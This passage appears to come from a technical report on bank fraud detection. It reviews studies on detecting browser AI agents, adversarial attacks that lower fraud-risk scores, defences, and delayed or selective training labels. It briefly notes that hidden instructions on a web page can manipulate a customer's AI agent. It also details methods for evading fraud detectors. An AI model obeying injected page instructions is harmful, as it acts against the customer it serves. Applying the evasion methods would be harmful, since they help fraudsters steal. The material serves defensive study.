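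An attacker can also replay recordings of real pointer movements. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues tested this in 524 sessions in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), and their detector identified every one. The attacker knew which features the detector used but could not inspect the model. The replay failed because the tool controlling the browser did not produce all the small pointer and scrolling events that a physical mouse does. An attacker who generated input in another way might not leave the same gaps.

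The detector in that experiment did not need to recognise the recordings. A bank could also look for repeated recordings, since a person is very unlikely to reproduce a long pointer path with exactly the same positions and timing. But Choudhary and colleagues adjusted the recordings to fit each new movement, as a real attacker would often have to. A search for exact copies would miss the adjusted versions, and a search for approximate copies might flag customers who repeat the same short movement at every login.

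### Recognising AI agents

AI agents that browse the web read a page, decide what to do, and then click or type. They can look different from both people and older bots. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to distinguish humans from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by an AI agent that made no attempt to imitate a person. Three detectors classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. When they added a separate category for agents and included examples in training, the new models recognised every agent session in the tests. All the sessions used the same AI system, Claude, and similar automation, so other agents might be harder to recognise.

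The June 2026 study *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* tested six agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. It compared their visits with those of humans and conventional automation tools, using evidence from the network address, the encrypted connection and the browser. A classifier then predicted the source of each visit.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
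|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Encrypted connection (TLS) | 45.4% |
| Network address and TLS | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Agents running in a data centre were generally easier to identify than those running on a user's own computer, which share the user's internet connection and sometimes browser. Several agents had "stealth" modes, but these could make them easier to detect by introducing attributes that contradicted each other. OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every bot defence in the study, including CAPTCHAs, even though their fingerprints contained enough evidence to identify them.

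All the human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers, so the 99.3% accuracy gives little indication of how often the classifier would mistake a bank's customers for agents.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and using a forum. Some agents pasted text, while others typed with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. All the agents scrolled in jumps. The classifier's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.82 with browser attributes alone and above 0.999 with behaviour alone. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that behaviour could distinguish agents with similar network fingerprints.

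Later work showed that such results can weaken on new devices. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the browser and network data from *FP-Agent*. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random agent session as more suspicious than a random human one. The AUC fell from 0.980 to 0.618 when the test sessions came from devices missing from the training data. Guessing would give 0.5, so the model had apparently learned more about the computers in the experiment than about agents in general.

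Nilforushan and colleagues also tested *FP-Agent*'s behavioural detector against an agent that imitated people. The detector classified all 30 sessions with imitated behaviour as human, but none of the 30 ordinary automated sessions. A check that combined behavioural and browser evidence flagged all 12 sessions that disguised only the browser and all 12 that disguised only the behaviour, but none of the 12 that disguised both.

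The timing between actions still gave some evidence of automation. When a form revealed a new field, the agent responded after 3.28 to 4.17 seconds, while people took from 2.15 to 9.02 seconds. This comparison included only five agent sessions and six human ones, too few for a bank to set a threshold from.

### When the agent works for the customer

Customers can now ask an agent to book travel, shop or fill in forms, so automation is weaker evidence of fraud than it was. In the invented detector, an agent in a data centre might trigger the features for a new device, an unfamiliar network and machine-like typing. The sum would be 1.5 and the score 0.82, so the bank would block the session even if the customer had asked the agent to pay a familiar payee.

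If the agent ran on the customer's usual computer, only the typing would look unusual and the score would be 0.08. Malware operating the same computer could produce exactly the same signals, so the bank cannot separate the two by changing the weight of machine-like typing. Raising the weight would also penalise honest customers who use agents, and lowering it would also help the malware.

Some agents identify themselves, such as ChatGPT Agent, which adds a cryptographic signature to its requests. The signature can show which service is operating the agent, but not whether the account holder asked for the payment. A fraudster with a stolen password could use the same service. *FP-Agent* notes that a malicious website can also manipulate a genuine customer's agent with instructions hidden on a page.

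A bank could let a recognised agent view balances or prepare a transfer, then ask the customer to approve the transfer on a registered phone. It should also keep agent sessions out of the customer's typing profile. Otherwise the profile would mix the customer's typing with the agent's and become less useful for recognising either.

### Customers who don't match the model

People's typing changes even without an obvious cause. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, the equal error rates of four methods rose from 14.6–27.2% to 25.5–37.1% when the profile was seven weeks old. The best method would then reject about one genuine attempt in four. All four got worse by similar amounts, so the researchers recommend updating profiles regularly. However, if updates are automatic, an attacker might gradually corrupt the stored profile.

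Illness, injury and tiredness can cause larger changes. *The utility of behavioral biometrics in user authentication and demographic characteristic detection*, a review of earlier research, lists injury, stress and distraction among the factors that reduce the accuracy of typing checks. Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2015), in *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard*, recorded 14 healthy people typing while groggy from sleep. A classifier using only key hold times detected the impairment with an AUC above 0.9.

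Hold times also differ in people with Parkinson's disease. *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning* cites a study that used hold times to distinguish patients from healthy people, with an AUC of 0.83 in a clinic and 0.76 in everyday settings such as the home. *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability* describes typing speed, delays and errors as possible signs of changes in movement and thinking. These studies give a bank reason to expect more false rejects when a customer's health changes, although they did not test fraud detectors. They also show that a typing profile can reveal sensitive medical information.

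A test of whether the user is human can misclassify people for similar reasons. The human participants in *FP-Agent* were all undergraduates, and a model trained on their data might flag an older customer's slow typing or hesitant pointer movements as unusual. Nilforushan and colleagues acknowledge that their false positive rate does not cover people who use assistive tools.

Assistive technology can also eliminate typing. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) gives the example of a blind or hands-free user whose voice assistant enters the text automatically. This may look to the bank like ordinary banking malware filling a field at once. Password managers can have the same effect for any customer.

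None of these studies measured how often a bank would wrongly challenge such customers. A bank could measure this by inviting people who use assistive tools to join its tests and reporting their false positive rate separately. Until it knows that rate, it can rely on other evidence when typing is missing or unusual, and offer a form of proof that does not require typing.

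## Searching for the inputs that lower a risk score

A fraudster who hides a new device or slows down automated typing is guessing what the bank checks. A more systematic attacker treats the detector as a mathematical function and searches for the easiest set of changes that gets a fraud approved. Researchers have tested such searches mostly on payment records and rarely on device signals.

### The cheapest change that works

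The attacker's problem is a constrained optimisation:

$$\min_{r' \in R} \; c(r, r') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s\big(\phi(r', H)\big) < \tau$$

- *r* is the raw input that the fraudster would send without any disguise, including the payment details and everything the device reports.
- *r′* is the altered input.
- *R* is the set of feasible inputs, meaning those that the fraudster can really send and that still achieve the theft.
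- *c*(*r*, *r′*) is the cost of the change in money or effort.
- *H* is the account history stored by the bank.
- *φ* is the software that turns the raw input and the history into features.
- *s* is the model's risk score for those features.
- *τ* is the threshold below which the bank approves the session.

In the invented detector, a fraudster who has already hidden the new device can get below the threshold by hiding either the typing or the network mismatch, and would choose whichever is easier. A bank that rejects contradictory fingerprints makes *R* smaller, because the fraudster has to change several attributes together.

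Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, use a similar formula but let the attacker change the features directly. They explain why cost is a better limit than the one used in image recognition, which keeps changes too small for a person to notice. A change from an Android phone to an iPhone has no natural size, and a fraudster doesn't need to hide changes that nobody will look at. Some later work still uses the older limit. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists device metadata among the features that attackers can manipulate, but lets each number change by at most a fixed amount. If that amount were 0.1, an attacker could change the "new device" feature from 1 to 0.9, a value that describes no real device.

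Kireev and colleagues also subtract the cost from the money gained, since a rational fraudster won't spend $50 to steal $20. They tested their attack on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online transactions, and let the attacker change the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device. At each step, the attack made the change that moved the score furthest per dollar. On average across three models, it succeeded in 45% of cases with a budget of $10 and 68% with no limit on spending. The average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

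The researchers estimated these costs from hypothetical methods of changing each feature, so the profits are only illustrative. The search also required the score after every trial and could take thousands of them, but a bank's customers normally see only whether it approved the payment.

### Features that depend on past payments

Fraudsters can change a feature such as the average payment over 30 days only by making new payments, and each payment changes several features at once.

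Suppose a customer has made nine payments in the past 30 days, totalling 540 euros, but none in the past day. A fraudster wants to send 900 euros to a new payee, in one payment or in ten on the same day. The bank includes the new payments when it calculates the features.

| Feature | Before | One payment of €900 | Ten payments of €90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in 30 days | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Total over 30 days | €540 | €1,440 | €1,440 |
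| Average over 30 days | €60 | €144 | €76 |
| Payments in the past day | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Payments to the new payee | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Splitting the money into smaller payments brings the average closer to normal but makes the number of payments in one day look suspicious. An attack that altered the features directly might result in a count of ten payments, a total of €1,440 and an average of €60. No real payments could produce those values, because ten payments totaling €1,440 average €144.

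In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tried three attacks from image recognition on the computed features of bank frauds. Two of the attacks fooled the neural network used to develop them more than 98% of the time. But only 16.1% of the altered frauds got past a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, even though it was trained on the same data. The attacks also made large changes to the computed features, and there may be no real payments that would produce the altered values.

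### Practising on a surrogate model

Carminati and colleagues designed an attack in which the attacker proposes real payments, calculates their features and tests them on a surrogate model. The attacker drops any payment the surrogate flags and sends the rest to the bank.

The researchers used two datasets from one banking group, with about 549,000 transactions from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. The data contained no known frauds, so they worked with bank experts to create synthetic ones, which made up about 1% of the total. In some of these frauds, a criminal used stolen credentials on another device. In others, malware took over a transfer on the victim's own device, so the network address and session were genuine.

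The detectors used features from both payments and sessions:

| Source | Examples of features | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, time of day | Choose freely |
| Payment history | Number, total and average of payments over periods from an hour to 30 days | Change only by making payments |
| Payee | Whether the account is new to the customer or in another country | Nothing, because the money had to reach a fixed account |
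| Network address | Whether the address is new or domestic, and the number and value of earlier payments from it | Use a domestic address |
| Session | Number and average value of payments in the same session | Start a new session for each payment |

The search covered only the transaction's amount and time. The attacker needed a month of the victim's transactions, which malware or a stolen login could provide, and a set of bank transactions to train the surrogate model.

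Carminati and colleagues compared attackers with four levels of knowledge. One black-box attacker had only the older dataset and did not know the detector's features or model. A second black-box attacker also had the detector's training data. The gray-box attacker had the older dataset and knew how the bank calculated its features. The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector to use as the surrogate.

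With white-box knowledge, every payment the attacker sent escaped detection. Against the random forest, however, the attacker sent only 31% to 39% of the planned payments, because the attacker's copy of the detector indicated that the bank would flag the rest.

The next table covers the other three levels of knowledge and three ways of dividing the stolen money, from 20 payments of €2,500 to five of €15,000. Banksealer was the system the bank used. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

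| Detector | Recall on ordinary synthetic frauds | Payments that evaded detection | Victims for whom the bank flagged a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 52–65% | 66–95% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 73–93% | 20–74% |
| Model trained with analysts' feedback | 89.7% | 45–90% | 28–100% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85–93% | 17–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 75–95% | 6–30% |

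Carminati and colleagues summarise their evasion rates as 60% to 100%, although some individual results were as low as 45%. Even without the attack, Banksealer missed 88.5% of ordinary synthetic frauds, so its results under attack are not clear evidence that the search helped. The attack made a large difference against the random forest, which had missed fewer than 4% of ordinary frauds.

The random forest still detected the attack on at least 66% of victims, even though it missed more than half of the individual fraudulent payments. Each victim's account had several such payments, and the bank needed to flag only one to discover the attack. If the bank froze the account after the first alert, it could also prevent the later payments.

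Extra knowledge helped little unless the attacker knew everything. Against the neural network, 85% to 89% of payments escaped detection when the attacker had black-box knowledge, and 85% to 93% did with gray-box knowledge. However, the older data came from the same bank, so the black-box attacker already knew a lot about how its customers behaved. A surrogate trained on another bank's data might work less well.

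*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação et al., 2021) adapted attacks on image classifiers to fraud and loan data. The original attacks never succeeded on a public set of loan applications because they stopped when the risk score fell below 0.5, while the model rejected any application above 0.192. With the correct threshold, the attacks succeeded every time, even when restricted to realistic values in fields that an applicant could edit.

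Cartella and colleagues, who worked at Sony, also used a surrogate to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and sent them to a real fraud detection system. The system gave 35 of them lower scores than before, but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. The test was small and the company kept the system's details secret, but the result suggests that an attack's success on a surrogate can greatly overstate its success against a real system.

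### Learning from accepted and rejected payments

The attack in *FRAUD-RLA* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The program chooses values for the features it controls, submits the payment, and receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. It then becomes more likely to choose values similar to those that worked. The attack needs neither a surrogate nor a victim's transaction history.

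The attacker may lose a stolen card when a payment is rejected, so the program has to balance trying new values against repeating ones that already work. The study measures the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts.

On payments from a public simulator, the results depended heavily on the detector and on what the attacker controlled:

| Detector and attacker's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
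|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest, no control over card or terminal history | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, all features | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network, no control over card or terminal history | 77–80% | 92–93% | 97% |

A terminal here is the shop or website that takes the payment. Fraudsters rarely control the history of the terminal or the cardholder, so the rows without this control are more realistic. Against the random forest, the attacker hardly improved even after thousands of attempts. The neural network gave much less protection, although the two detectors had almost the same recall on ordinary fraud.

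Several assumptions favoured the attacker. The program always received the outcome of each attempt immediately, and it could make 4,000 attempts without losing access to cards. The datasets contained equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, and the attack did not handle categorical features such as device model or browser name. *FRAUD-RLA* presents the attack as a way to test detectors and says the attack would need further work to threaten a real system.

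### Why impossible records mislead

Researchers can misjudge a detector's security if their attacks produce records that could not exist. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes an attack on credit scoring that accounted for feasibility and financial gain, and one on intrusion detection that accounted only for whether the model made a mistake.

One remedy is to remove impossible records after the attack. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, showed in August 2026 that this can also be misleading. Their benchmark has four public datasets:

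- 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent, with most features anonymised
- 590,540 online payments from IEEE-CIS, of which 3.5% are fraudulent
- 1,340,968 loans from Lending Club, of which 20% ended in default
- 1,296,675 simulated card payments from Sparkov, of which 0.6% are fraudulent

The researchers used a tenth of each dataset and tested a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averaged the predictions of these two models and a logistic regression. In their main attack, the attacker had full access to the neural network but could change each processed feature only slightly.

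The attack had four versions. The simplest could make any change within the limit. The second discarded invalid records afterwards. The third, which was more realistic, repaired each record after every step of the search. The strictest also prevented changes to features outside the attacker's control. For example, a borrower could change the stated income or the loan amount but not a credit bureau's records. In the IEEE-CIS data, the attacker could influence transaction fields but not the payment company's internal risk features.

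The repairs depended on the dataset. For loans, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term, so the researchers recalculated it after every step. For payments, they gave each categorical field, such as card type, a single valid value, so that a payment couldn't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

To measure the results, Zeng and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises a detector's precision at every level of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, while one that guesses scores about the same as the fraud rate. They also counted the valid records for which the attack changed the model's decision. These counts, averaged over three runs, are in brackets:

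| Test of the neural network | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Any small change | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.075 (0) | 0.005 (0) |
| Invalid records removed afterwards | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.433 (0) | 0.626 (0) |
| Records repaired during the attack | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.440 (17.0) |
| Records repaired, only features the attacker controls | 0.105 (2,832.3) | 0.412 (4.3) | 0.501 (13.0) |

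For loans, the original attack changed thousands of decisions, but nearly all of the altered records broke the instalment formula. Removing these invalid records made the model look almost perfectly safe. When the attack was limited from the start to changes that satisfied the formula, it found thousands of valid records that changed the model's decision. An attacker who knows how loans work would also keep to the formula.

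For the online payments, the unrestricted attack overstated how easily a fraudster could evade the detector. It almost destroyed the detector's ability to find fraud, and repairing the records hardly changed that. But once the attacker could no longer alter the company's internal features, PR-AUC recovered to 0.412, close to its value without an attack, because the model relied mainly on information that a fraudster could not change.

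Restricting the attacker increased the number of valid changes for loans. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions in both tests with repairs, but in the less restricted test, about a quarter of the altered records still broke some other rule. Preventing changes to the lender's own data also prevented those violations.

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models, so a bank could choose a different detector depending on which test it read. Zeng and colleagues compared all three detectors on the online payments using another attack, which relies on a model's scores without access to its internals. When the attack could make any small change, the neural network did best and XGBoost worst. After the researchers removed invalid records, those two swapped places.

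FraudBench counts every changed decision, including legitimate records that the model newly flags, so a change does not always mean that a fraud escaped. Its limit on how far each feature can change does not reflect how difficult or expensive the change would be for a fraudster. Three runs are also few for the anonymised card data, where results varied widely because fraud is so rare.

Writing the right rules is also difficult. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) used software to find relationships in the data. In one of their examples, an altered description of a phishing page lists 100% of its links as empty but 20% as leading to other sites, which is impossible. Earlier research had suggested that such rules made attacks much harder, with success rates of at most 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same type of rules and a better search, so a failed attack may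 mean that the search was poor rather than that the model is secure.

### Device and session data in these tests

None of these studies describes sending altered fingerprints from a real phone or browser and measuring how a bank's risk score changed. Carminati and colleagues included network and session features, but their search did not vary them. Kireev and colleagues changed the device type in a stored record without checking whether the rest of the fingerprint would match. Zeng and colleagues describe rules for online payments that concern products, cards, amounts and counts.

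The closest test used browsing behaviour. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (2019), Guo, Li and colleagues attacked a detector that the Chinese shopping site Taobao used to find fake purchases that sellers arranged to make their goods appear popular. Some of the detector's features counted how often a user had added products in each category to a shopping cart or list of favourites over about 30 days.

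The researchers added such actions to stored records of fraudulent purchases. With 20 extra actions, their attack fooled the detector in 54.1% of cases where the user already had a browsing history, which averaged 377 actions. For users with no history, it succeeded in 84.9% of cases. Taobao's experts confirmed that fraudsters could make a sample of these changes, and some fraudsters already used scripts that visited other items before buying the intended one. But the researchers did not run such scripts on the site, where the timing or the device might have revealed them.

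It is hard to predict how results from payment data would carry over to device fingerprints. Fraudsters control their own devices completely and can try a new fingerprint without spending money on a payment. But a search that changed attributes independently would produce many fingerprints that a consistency check could reject, just as FraudBench's unrestricted attack produced impossible loans.

### Training on evasive examples

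A bank can generate evasive frauds itself and add them, labelled as fraud, to the detector's training data. This method, called adversarial training, worked well at Taobao. The strongest attacks had reduced the detector's average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC, from 0.892 to between 0.2 and 0.25. After adversarial training, it stayed at or above 0.859 in every test, including some with more added actions than the training examples had. Without an attack, it was 0.890, only slightly below the original 0.892.

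Taobao adopted the method for its live detector in November 2018. Guo and colleagues do not report whether real fraudsters then found it harder to avoid detection. They trained the model with a fast attack that took about a tenth of a second per example, and tested it against slower, stronger ones. This is better evidence of robustness than testing against only the attack used in training.

FraudBench found smaller and less consistent gains. The next table gives PR-AUC under attack. It uses the strictest test for every dataset except the anonymised card data, because the researchers could not write rules for it.

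| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Extreme values limited | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped on the three datasets with rules, but Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the model with the same kind of attack. Limiting extreme values did not help on any dataset, perhaps because successful changes can produce ordinary values. On two of the datasets, combining several models worked worse than using the neural network alone.

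Removing features that attackers can manipulate can reduce accuracy more when the model has few other signals. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with removing the card type, email domain and device type from their detector. Removing them made the attack impossible but reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Adversarial training was a better compromise against attackers with small budgets, but training the detector to resist an attacker willing to spend $30 reduced accuracy so much that removing the features was preferable.

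A bank also has to estimate the attacker's budget. If it prepares for someone who will spend $10 and the attacker spends $1,000, the attack can still be very profitable. Kireev and colleagues got better results against profit-seeking attackers by giving valuable transactions stronger protection, because a fraudster will spend more on an attack when there is more money to steal.

### Hiding scores and limiting attempts

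Hiding risk scores prevents some efficient searches, including the one that Kireev and colleagues used, and costs the bank almost nothing. But *FRAUD-RLA* needed only accept or reject responses, and the surrogate attack by Carminati and colleagues did not need to query the bank's detector. In a limited comparison on XGBoost in FraudBench, an attack that used only decisions reduced PR-AUC to 0.060 for online payments and 0.185 for loans, almost the same as one that used scores (0.037 and 0.179). The decision-only attack ran just twice on the online payments and once on the loans.

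Attackers need transaction data to train a surrogate model, so banks should protect old records as well as recent ones. In tests by Carminati and colleagues, data from two years earlier was nearly as useful to the attacker as the detector's own training data. Deleting or encrypting only recent records would give little protection if an old copy had leaked.

Limiting repeated attempts could help more, at least for some models. The averages in *FRAUD-RLA* imply that when the attacker controlled every feature, about 15% of its first 300 attempts against the random forest succeeded, then about 46% of the next 700 and about 88% of the last 3,000. A bank that stopped the attacker after 300 attempts would have approved about 45 frauds. The same limit would have been much less effective with the neural network, which accepted 72% of the first 300.

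The bank has to recognise that the attempts come from the same attacker. A limit on each card or device does little if the fraudster changes both every time, and Wu and colleagues found that attackers testing stolen passwords usually gave each account a separate fingerprint. A limit on a network address could also block honest customers who share it, such as those at a university. *FRAUD-RLA* did not test any such limits or measure how many honest customers they would affect.

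Retraining can also interrupt a search, because changes that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. But the new model's training data may include payments that evaded the old one.

### Varying the decisions

If a bank always uses a threshold of 0.30, an attacker who repeats similar sessions can gradually find it. The bank could instead vary the threshold at random between 0.25 and 0.35. A session with a score of 0.28 would then sometimes pass and sometimes lead to a challenge. To be sure of approval, the attacker would need a score below 0.25, which might require another change. Some honest customers with scores between 0.25 and 0.30 would have to supply extra proof, while some fraudsters with scores between 0.30 and 0.35 would get through.

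Randomly challenging sessions with low scores would interrupt many more people. In the earlier example of a million payments, the detector flagged 10,790. Challenging 1% of the others would add about 9,900, nearly all of them legitimate. The random challenges probably wouldn't confuse the attacker much either, since a successful method would still work 99 times out of 100.

None of these studies tested random decisions, so the benefit of randomness is uncertain. An attacker can average the results of repeated attempts, so varying the threshold would probably work best with a limit on attempts. A bank could simulate an attack like *FRAUD-RLA* to test both measures before using them on customers, counting the successful frauds and the extra challenges to honest customers.

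## How outcomes become training labels

Most of the labels a bank uses to retrain its fraud detector mark a payment as legitimate simply because no one has complained about it. A few come from a customer or an employee who has looked at the payment.

### Where labels come from

The most direct source of fraud labels is a customer who reports a payment they did not make. The report may come within minutes if the bank sends an alert for every payment, or weeks later if the customer reads only a monthly statement. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) note in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that the paperwork for a dispute can add a substantial delay. In authorised push payment fraud, victims may not realise for months that someone deceived them. Some customers report genuine payments by mistake, for example because they don't recognise a shop's name, and others falsely deny a payment to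 get their money back. An outsider can influence these labels by making false reports from accounts they control, or by convincing a victim that nothing is wrong.

A customer's report of fraud on a card payment can lead to a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the shop. Shops and their payment firms may learn of the fraud only then, often more than a month after the payment. Any error in the customer's report carries over to the chargeback. A firm can also mislabel chargebacks if it does not separate fraud from other disputes, such as those over missing deliveries.

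Analysts are faster. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), their investigations take minutes to days, but they can overlook frauds that are well hidden or that they have no time to examine properly. One decision can produce several labels, because investigators who confirm a fraud typically check all the card's recent transactions. Some systems also extend analysts' labels to related transactions. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) found that adding analysts' labels improved recall by an average of 6.8% on one dataset, and that extending them in this way added another 2.3%. A wrong decision could spread in the same way. Analysts often rely on the customer's answer to a call or message, so a criminal who controls the customer's phone may be able to answer in the customer's place.

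A failed challenge gives an immediate but ambiguous result. The person may be a fraudster, or a customer who has lost their phone or given up. Anyone with a stolen password can also fail challenges on the victim's account. Passing a challenge does not prove that the user is legitimate either, because some malware can read the codes that banks send by text message.

Automatic blocks happen immediately, and an outsider can trigger them at will by sending sessions that look suspicious. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* argues that blocked transactions should not count as labelled, because a block is evidence only that the system flagged the transaction as suspicious.

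Payments still unlabelled after a waiting period, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues put at about a month, are labelled legitimate by default. This rule mislabels every fraud that nobody reports. In the card-fraud case in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, police labels confirmed only 17% of the users flagged by a new detection method. After checking unlabelled users by hand, the researchers estimated that at least 87% of those flagged were fraudsters. A model trained on the police labels alone would have learned to classify most of them as honest customers.

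A simulation in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse company data, shows how such labels can also distort an evaluation. A delivery company's risk system had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, nearly all of whom were thieves. Of the 456 it left active, 254 were also thieves. The AI model GPT-6 Astra built a detector using the labels its instructions recommended, which were past deactivations and confirmed theft cases. The detector's AUC of 0.932 measured how well it agreed with the company's earlier decisions, which had missed many of the thieves.

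The default rule is the easiest for an outsider to exploit. To get a session labeled legitimate, they only have to avoid doing anything that someone would report.

### Retraining before the reports arrive

How long a bank should wait depends on its place in the payment chain. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time from the first fraud on a card to the decision to block the card. Investigators blocked about 1% of the compromised cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

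Payment firms can wait much longer. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, give the delays at Ant International for payments made in April and May 2026, combining fraud reports from banks with fraud chargebacks:

| Days since the payment | Share of fraud labels received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

These shares include only labels that had arrived by 26 October, so the true figures are lower if more reports came later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model.

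A firm with Ant's delays that retrained after 30 days would record about a third of these frauds as legitimate. The errors all go in one direction because payments are labeled legitimate unless someone reports them as fraud. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from a delay that affects all labels equally, which only makes a performance estimate out of date. The estimate becomes biased if a label's arrival depends on the label itself or on the model's decision.

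Waiting for labels also has a drawback, because fraud changes and the training data become outdated. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million card transactions to compare a model trained on the latest week of transactions, with every label known, with one whose training data were a week older. In the 2014–15 data, 63% of the first model's alerts were frauds, compared with 57% for the second. In the 2013 data, the figures were 58% and 50%. The researchers assumed that every label was correct after a week, so these differences don't include the effect of wrong labels.

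A sudden attack can be over before its labels are ready. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, replayed nine weeks of payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and let their system learn from each outcome only after two weeks. In the eighth week, frauds rose from 90 to 235, of which 206 belonged to one coordinated attack. No system in the replay could learn from that week's labels before the data ended. Periodic retraining raised a conventional model's recall on the attack by only 9.2 percentage points, because even its latest version predated the new pattern.

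Even perfect old labels cannot establish how well the detector works today. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that the same evidence is consistent with all the payments a bank now approves automatically being honest or all of them being fraudulent. To rule out the second case, the bank has to assume a limit on how fast fraud can change.

### What a blocked payment hides

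If the bank blocks the 900-euro transfer from the earlier example, the money never leaves the account, so nobody reports a loss. If the customer was honest and paid another way, the bank may never find out. This is called the selective labels problem. The bank sees outcomes only for some payments because the detector's decisions prevent it from observing the rest.

A bank can leave blocked payments out of the training data, but then the data for the next model will contain few of the riskiest cases. If the bank instead labels blocked payments as confirmed fraud, the next model will be trained to treat legitimate payments that the previous model blocked by mistake as fraud.

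Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested the second practice, which they describe as common, in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. They used more than 500,000 real online applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. Their simulation had four rounds, a month apart. In the first, they trained a model on three months of applications with their real labels. They used the fourth month to set a threshold at which the model flagged 5% of legitimate applications, and the fifth to test the model at that threshold.

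In each later round, the test moved forward by a month and the training data grew to include newer applications. Every application that an earlier model had flagged had a fraud label, whether or not it was fraudulent. Frauds that the model had missed also had fraud labels, since a bank would eventually discover them.

By the last round, the model was wrongly flagging 30% of honest applicants in the older age group, up from 8% in the first. The paper also describes a threefold rise for younger applicants, but prints 15% for both rounds, apparently by mistake. A bank in this position would still have believed its false positive rate was 5%, because the data it used to set the threshold contained the same false labels. If the previous model had flagged an honest applicant, flagging that applicant again no longer counted as an error.

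The low fraud rate helps explain the size of the effect. If 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, a model with a 5% false positive rate flags 4,950 honest applicants and at most 1,000 fraudsters, so at least 83% of the resulting fraud labels are false. A bank that automatically blocks only the applications with the very highest scores would create fewer false labels, and its model might deteriorate more slowly.

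Pombal and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each age group to equalise their false positive rates, but the gap between the groups still tended to widen as false labels accumulated. Discarding the oldest training data seemed to bring the real false positive rate closer to the apparent one, but it widened the gap between the groups.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows theoretically that repeated retraining on selectively labelled data can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that retraining would produce if every outcome were visible.

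Two later studies tried to estimate the hidden outcomes using real payment data. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used about 2.06 million approved eBay payments with labels and 3.91 million blocked ones without. They trained one system on the approved payments alone and another on both groups. For the blocked payments, the second system was trained on eBay's newest risk scores instead of treating the old block as proof of fraud.

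The next table gives precision by value, the share of the blocked money that was fraudulent, over four later months.

| Share of fraud value caught | eBay's existing score | Trained on approved payments | Trained on approved and blocked payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 50% | 55% |
| 85% | 40% | 44% | 46% |
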